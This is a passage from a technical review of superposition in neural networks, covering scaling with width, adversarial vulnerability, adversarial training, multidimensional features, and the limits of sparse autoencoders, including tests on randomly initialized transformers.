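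| Toy model, looser | 20 | 41–46 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.0056–0.0063 |
| Language models | 2,560–5,120 | unknown | unknown | 0.0005–0.0036 |

Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that a language model doesn't operate under the pressure that produces strong interference in the tight toy model, because its dimensions share so little information. They don't claim to refute superposition. Low shared information can't rule it out, because the looser toy model (second row) stores more than two features per dimension, yet its dimensions are almost as independent as those of a language model.

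We should expect low coupling between dimensions if many features are evenly spread. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane are in superposition, but if they are independent and vary equally, the plane's two coordinates are exactly uncorrelated. With n independent features in random directions, the correlation between two coordinates is typically about 1/√n in size, so a layer with more features would look less coupled. The comparison does show that a five-dimensional toy model is a poor guide to how strongly any two dimensions of a language model depend on each other.

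Being able to detect concepts from signs isn't evidence against superposition either, because the same method found 88–100% of the features stored in the toy models, where superposition was certainly present.

### Loss and width

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power law in model size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition explains part of this pattern. The argument starts from the overlap between random directions.

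Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have a typical overlap of size 1/√m. If we choose axes so that the first vector lies along one of them, the overlap is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so the squared overlap averages 1/m.

An active feature adds interference of about 1/√m to the reading of every other feature. A ReLU with a negative bias of about that size can remove most of it, but the bias also lowers the active feature's own output by about 1/√m. Squaring either error gives about 1/m. This is a heuristic argument, and Liu and colleagues haven't solved for the best weights. Guo and colleagues found the same rate in toy models wide enough to store every feature.

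Liu and colleagues tested it on a version of the 2022 model with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled superposition with weight decay. Ordinary decay shrank the less important directions to zero and left weak superposition, while a term that pulled every direction towards length 1 produced strong superposition.

With weak superposition, the loss comes mainly from features the network drops. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−α, the total frequency of all features after the first m is roughly proportional to m^−(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width would then cut the loss by only about 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

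With strong superposition, doubling the width roughly halved the loss for three very different frequency distributions. But when the data were highly skewed (α above about 1.5), the loss fell faster with width, and the scaling exponent rose from 1 to roughly 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues can only partly explain this pattern.

They then turned to four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and the rows of the output matrix as feature directions. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. They fitted the models' losses with

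L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is a constant for each combination of model family and test data, to allow for the part of the loss that width can't reduce. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, and a similar calculation from the published Chinchilla scaling law gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts an exponent of 1 under strong superposition and a much slower fall under weak superposition.

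The match is close enough to take seriously, but it is indirect. Larger models in these families are also deeper, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate, but they haven't measured it. The overlaps are also weak evidence on their own, because any set of directions spread evenly through the space would have squared overlaps of about 1/m, whether or not overlap limits the model's performance. Shi and colleagues also note that the measurements cover only the output matrix, not the layers before it.

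A more direct test would vary the amount of superposition across language models of the same width and depth. If Liu and colleagues are right, the models with more superposition should have lower loss. They point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps its weight vectors at length 1 and trains faster, as a possible example, but it also differs from ordinary transformers in other ways.

### Why interference could help an attacker

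In the 2022 toy model, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause errors) rose with the number of features per dimension, and the geometry explains why. If every feature direction has length 1, changing the inputs by δ changes the reading of feature i by

Σ (W_i · W_j) δ_j

An attacker who changes the features by a total of size r moves feature i's reading most when the change δ_j to each feature j is proportional to the overlap W_i · W_j. The reading then moves by r/√D_i, where D_i is the feature's dimensionality. This is r for a feature with its own dimension and 3.2r for one with a tenth of a dimension, even though the attacker has barely changed that feature itself. The network's biases can suppress the small interference on ordinary inputs, but not the interference from a combination of changes chosen to add up.

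Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples in general. In their toy models, adversarial vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. Their evidence from ResNet-18 is less direct. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately at the same sparsity. This could have causes other than reduced superposition.

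Stevinson and colleagues studied a toy classifier whose input contains evidence for each of several classes. The correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input linearly into a few dimensions and then scores the classes. The researchers calculated the best attack from the weights and compared it with attacks found by following the gradient, which gave cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

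That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a linear network has the same gradient everywhere and the formula for the best attack is that gradient. The controls are more informative. When the network had one dimension per class, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

An attack designed for one network often works on another. In the toy classifiers, this transfer depended on whether the two networks had arranged their classes in the same way. With independent inputs, each network learned its own arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated so that each class tended to occur with its neighbours on a circle, networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

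### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether this geometry affects classifiers of real images by training vision transformers, each with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car also shifts the scores for horse, ship and other classes. The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions and compared them with the effects of actual attacks, leaving out the original and target classes. The table gives the average correlation and the classification accuracy on unaltered images.

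| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 correlation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 correlation | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 59% | 0.61 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 79% | 0.48 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 87% | 0.42 | 68% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 89% | 0.34 | 70% |

Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the CIFAR-10 network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

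The results show that overlaps between classes shape an attack's side effects, but not that the overlaps make the attack possible. Some of the rise in correlation probably comes simply from the narrow layer having fewer dimensions. For small changes, the shift in each class's score depends on how the attack moves the activation in that layer. With two dimensions, any move from truck towards car has to be fairly close to the predicted direction, while with ten it can differ much more.

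Shi and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, resistance to adversarial attack stayed low and roughly flat as the width of the last layer changed. If superposition in that layer were the main cause of vulnerability, widening it should have made the networks harder to attack. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary. Their toy classifiers support that claim, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that other causes matter too.

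### Adversarial training can increase the feature count

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data so that the network learns to resist attacks. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, we might expect this training to reduce superposition, as it did in Gorton and Lewis's toy models.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that the network stops representing features that are easy to attack. Elimadi gave a toy model 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. At four levels of sparsity, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest sparsity levels, a normally trained network kept all 100.

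The data made this outcome likely. The attacks had a size of about 1, a tenth of the average input size, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore change any weak feature by several times its maximum value. Elimadi also limited the experiments to sparsity levels at which adversarial training was known to drop more features. The explanation is plausible for that range, but other mechanisms may operate outside it.

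Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on image classifiers depended on the number of classes and the width of the network. Training increased the effective number of features by up to twofold with two classes, but often reduced it with ten, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many. Most of the gain in late layers disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide.

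They conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks without it have to drop some. Elimadi's toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, would belong to the second group. Some results don't fit even this account. For example, moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features, and stronger training then reduced it.

These findings contradict the simple prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. They don't rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability to attacks, because adversarial training changes many things, and a network could represent more features while reducing the overlaps that matter most. The findings also depend on the SAE-based count, which can rise if the SAE splits features more finely. Testing whether interference causes vulnerability would take an experiment that changes only the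 interference, at a fixed width and accuracy, and measures robustness.

### Features that need several dimensions

The toy model gives each feature one direction. Language models break this assumption in at least some cases. The best-known example is the months of the year, which they represent as a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a general test for when a feature needs several dimensions. A group of dimensions counts as a single multidimensional feature if no change of coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A position that is equally likely to be anywhere in a rectangle fails the test because its two coordinates are independent. A point on a circle passes because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

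To look for such features, they grouped an SAE's latents by the similarity of their directions and examined how the activations varied within each group. In GPT-2, they found the years of the twentieth century as well as the circles of weekdays and months.

Some such features have shapes other than circles. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters on the current line as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Several latents each cover one stretch of the curve. A list of those latents would be accurate but wouldn't show that they all measure the same quantity.

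The toy model also uses the same direction to store and read a feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested whether this holds for SAE latents by comparing the input tokens a latent's encoder responds to with the output tokens its decoder promotes. In Llama-3.1-8B, early latents mostly recognised particular input tokens, and late ones mostly promoted particular output tokens. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, the two sets of tokens largely matched. Using one direction for both storing and reading may therefore be a reasonable simplification for the Gemma 2 models but a poor one for Llama-3.1-8B.

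### What SAEs leave out

If activations were a sparse sum of feature directions plus a little random noise, the only error left by an ideal SAE would be the noise. The errors of actual SAEs have much more structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error, and over 90% of its size. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

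In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (2024), Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions. The reconstruction errors changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as errors of the same size in random directions.

Structured error, meaning error that depends on the activation, shows that an SAE hasn't captured everything the model uses, but not which assumption has failed. Features that aren't linear are one possible cause. But SAEs also produce structured error on SynthSAEBench, where all the features are linear, because they mix correlated features together and leave many out.

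### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) undermined a common argument for SAEs with a control experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and scored the latents by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activity. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from trained models. Measures of reconstruction were also similar.

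SAE latents with clear meanings are evidence that a language model learned the corresponding features only if such latents are more likely when the model has learned them than when it has not. People commonly infer learning from the clear meanings without making this comparison. A random transformer has learned nothing, so if its latents score just as well, the score is no evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues varied whether the model had learned anything. The SAEs with partly frozen random weights exposed a different problem, because those experiments varied how much the SAE had learned.

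Latents from a random transformer can correspond to real features of its activations. Each token has its own random vector, and later layers preserve much of the information about which token is present. Text is also sparse in that only one of tens of thousands of tokens occupies each position. A latent that responds to the word "file" therefore corresponds to something the activations represent, but it would be a mistake to attribute that feature to training. The same problem affects estimates of how many features a layer holds, because random vectors for 50,000 tokens in 512 dimensions already overlap.

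One reply is that trained models have richer latents than random ones, even if their average scores are similar. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had run a version of the control on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). With random weights, many latents responded to a single token, and the team couldn't find sensible interpretations for most of the others. Heap and colleagues also recommend measuring how abstract the latents are, since a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe but shows little about what the model has learned.

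Other measurements do distinguish trained models from random ones. In untrained models, the sign-based method of Nalagatla and colleagues detected at most 11 of the 175 concepts. Each concept is a group of different words with related meanings, so identifying single tokens isn't enough to find it. The method doesn't use an SAE, so this result is evidence about trained representations, not about whether SAEs can distinguish them from random ones.

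Another reply is to test how latents affect the model's output. Liu and Deng picked latents whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens, switched each one off on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of the latent's top token. They compared each with another latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and changed the activation by the same amount, but didn't promote a coherent group. In 16 sets of 100 latents from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latents.

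Part of this effect follows from how the latents were chosen. Removing a direction that points towards a token's output vector will lower that token's score unless later layers compensate. The experiment shows that later layers generally don't, and that the latent affects that token as predicted. It doesn't show that the latent is one of the model's own units of computation. Repeating the experiment on a transformer with random weights would show how much of the effect depends on training.

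### Predictions that remain untested

Researchers without a list of true features can still measure overlaps between known output directions, test whether an intervention has the effect that an explanation predicts, and vary the supposed cause to see whether the effect follows. Most of the evidence above is weakest on the last of these, because language models of different sizes differ in depth as well as width, and adversarial training alters much more than superposition.

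Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary networks. An ordinary network computes every neuron on every input, so giving each rare feature its own neuron wastes computation. A mixture-of-experts model computes only some of its neurons on each input, so it could have more dedicated neurons for the same amount of arithmetic. Many large language models now use this design, which would be fairly easy to vary, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction.

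In a related experiment, Kong and colleagues split neurons into a larger number of neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On simple logical tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved, most of all when each original neuron had been handling many features. This is consistent with the idea that sharing neurons between features reduces accuracy. A direct test would compare a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one trained on the same text with the same amount of compute. It would also need a measure of superposition that doesn't change merely because the SAE fits one architecture better than the other.

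The toy model's sudden transitions and regular shapes are harder to look for in trained networks. They appeared when every feature had the same importance and sparsity, which is not true of any natural dataset. Even if a language model arranged five features in a pentagon, researchers would have to identify all five correctly to see it, and an SAE that merged or split any of them would hide the shape.
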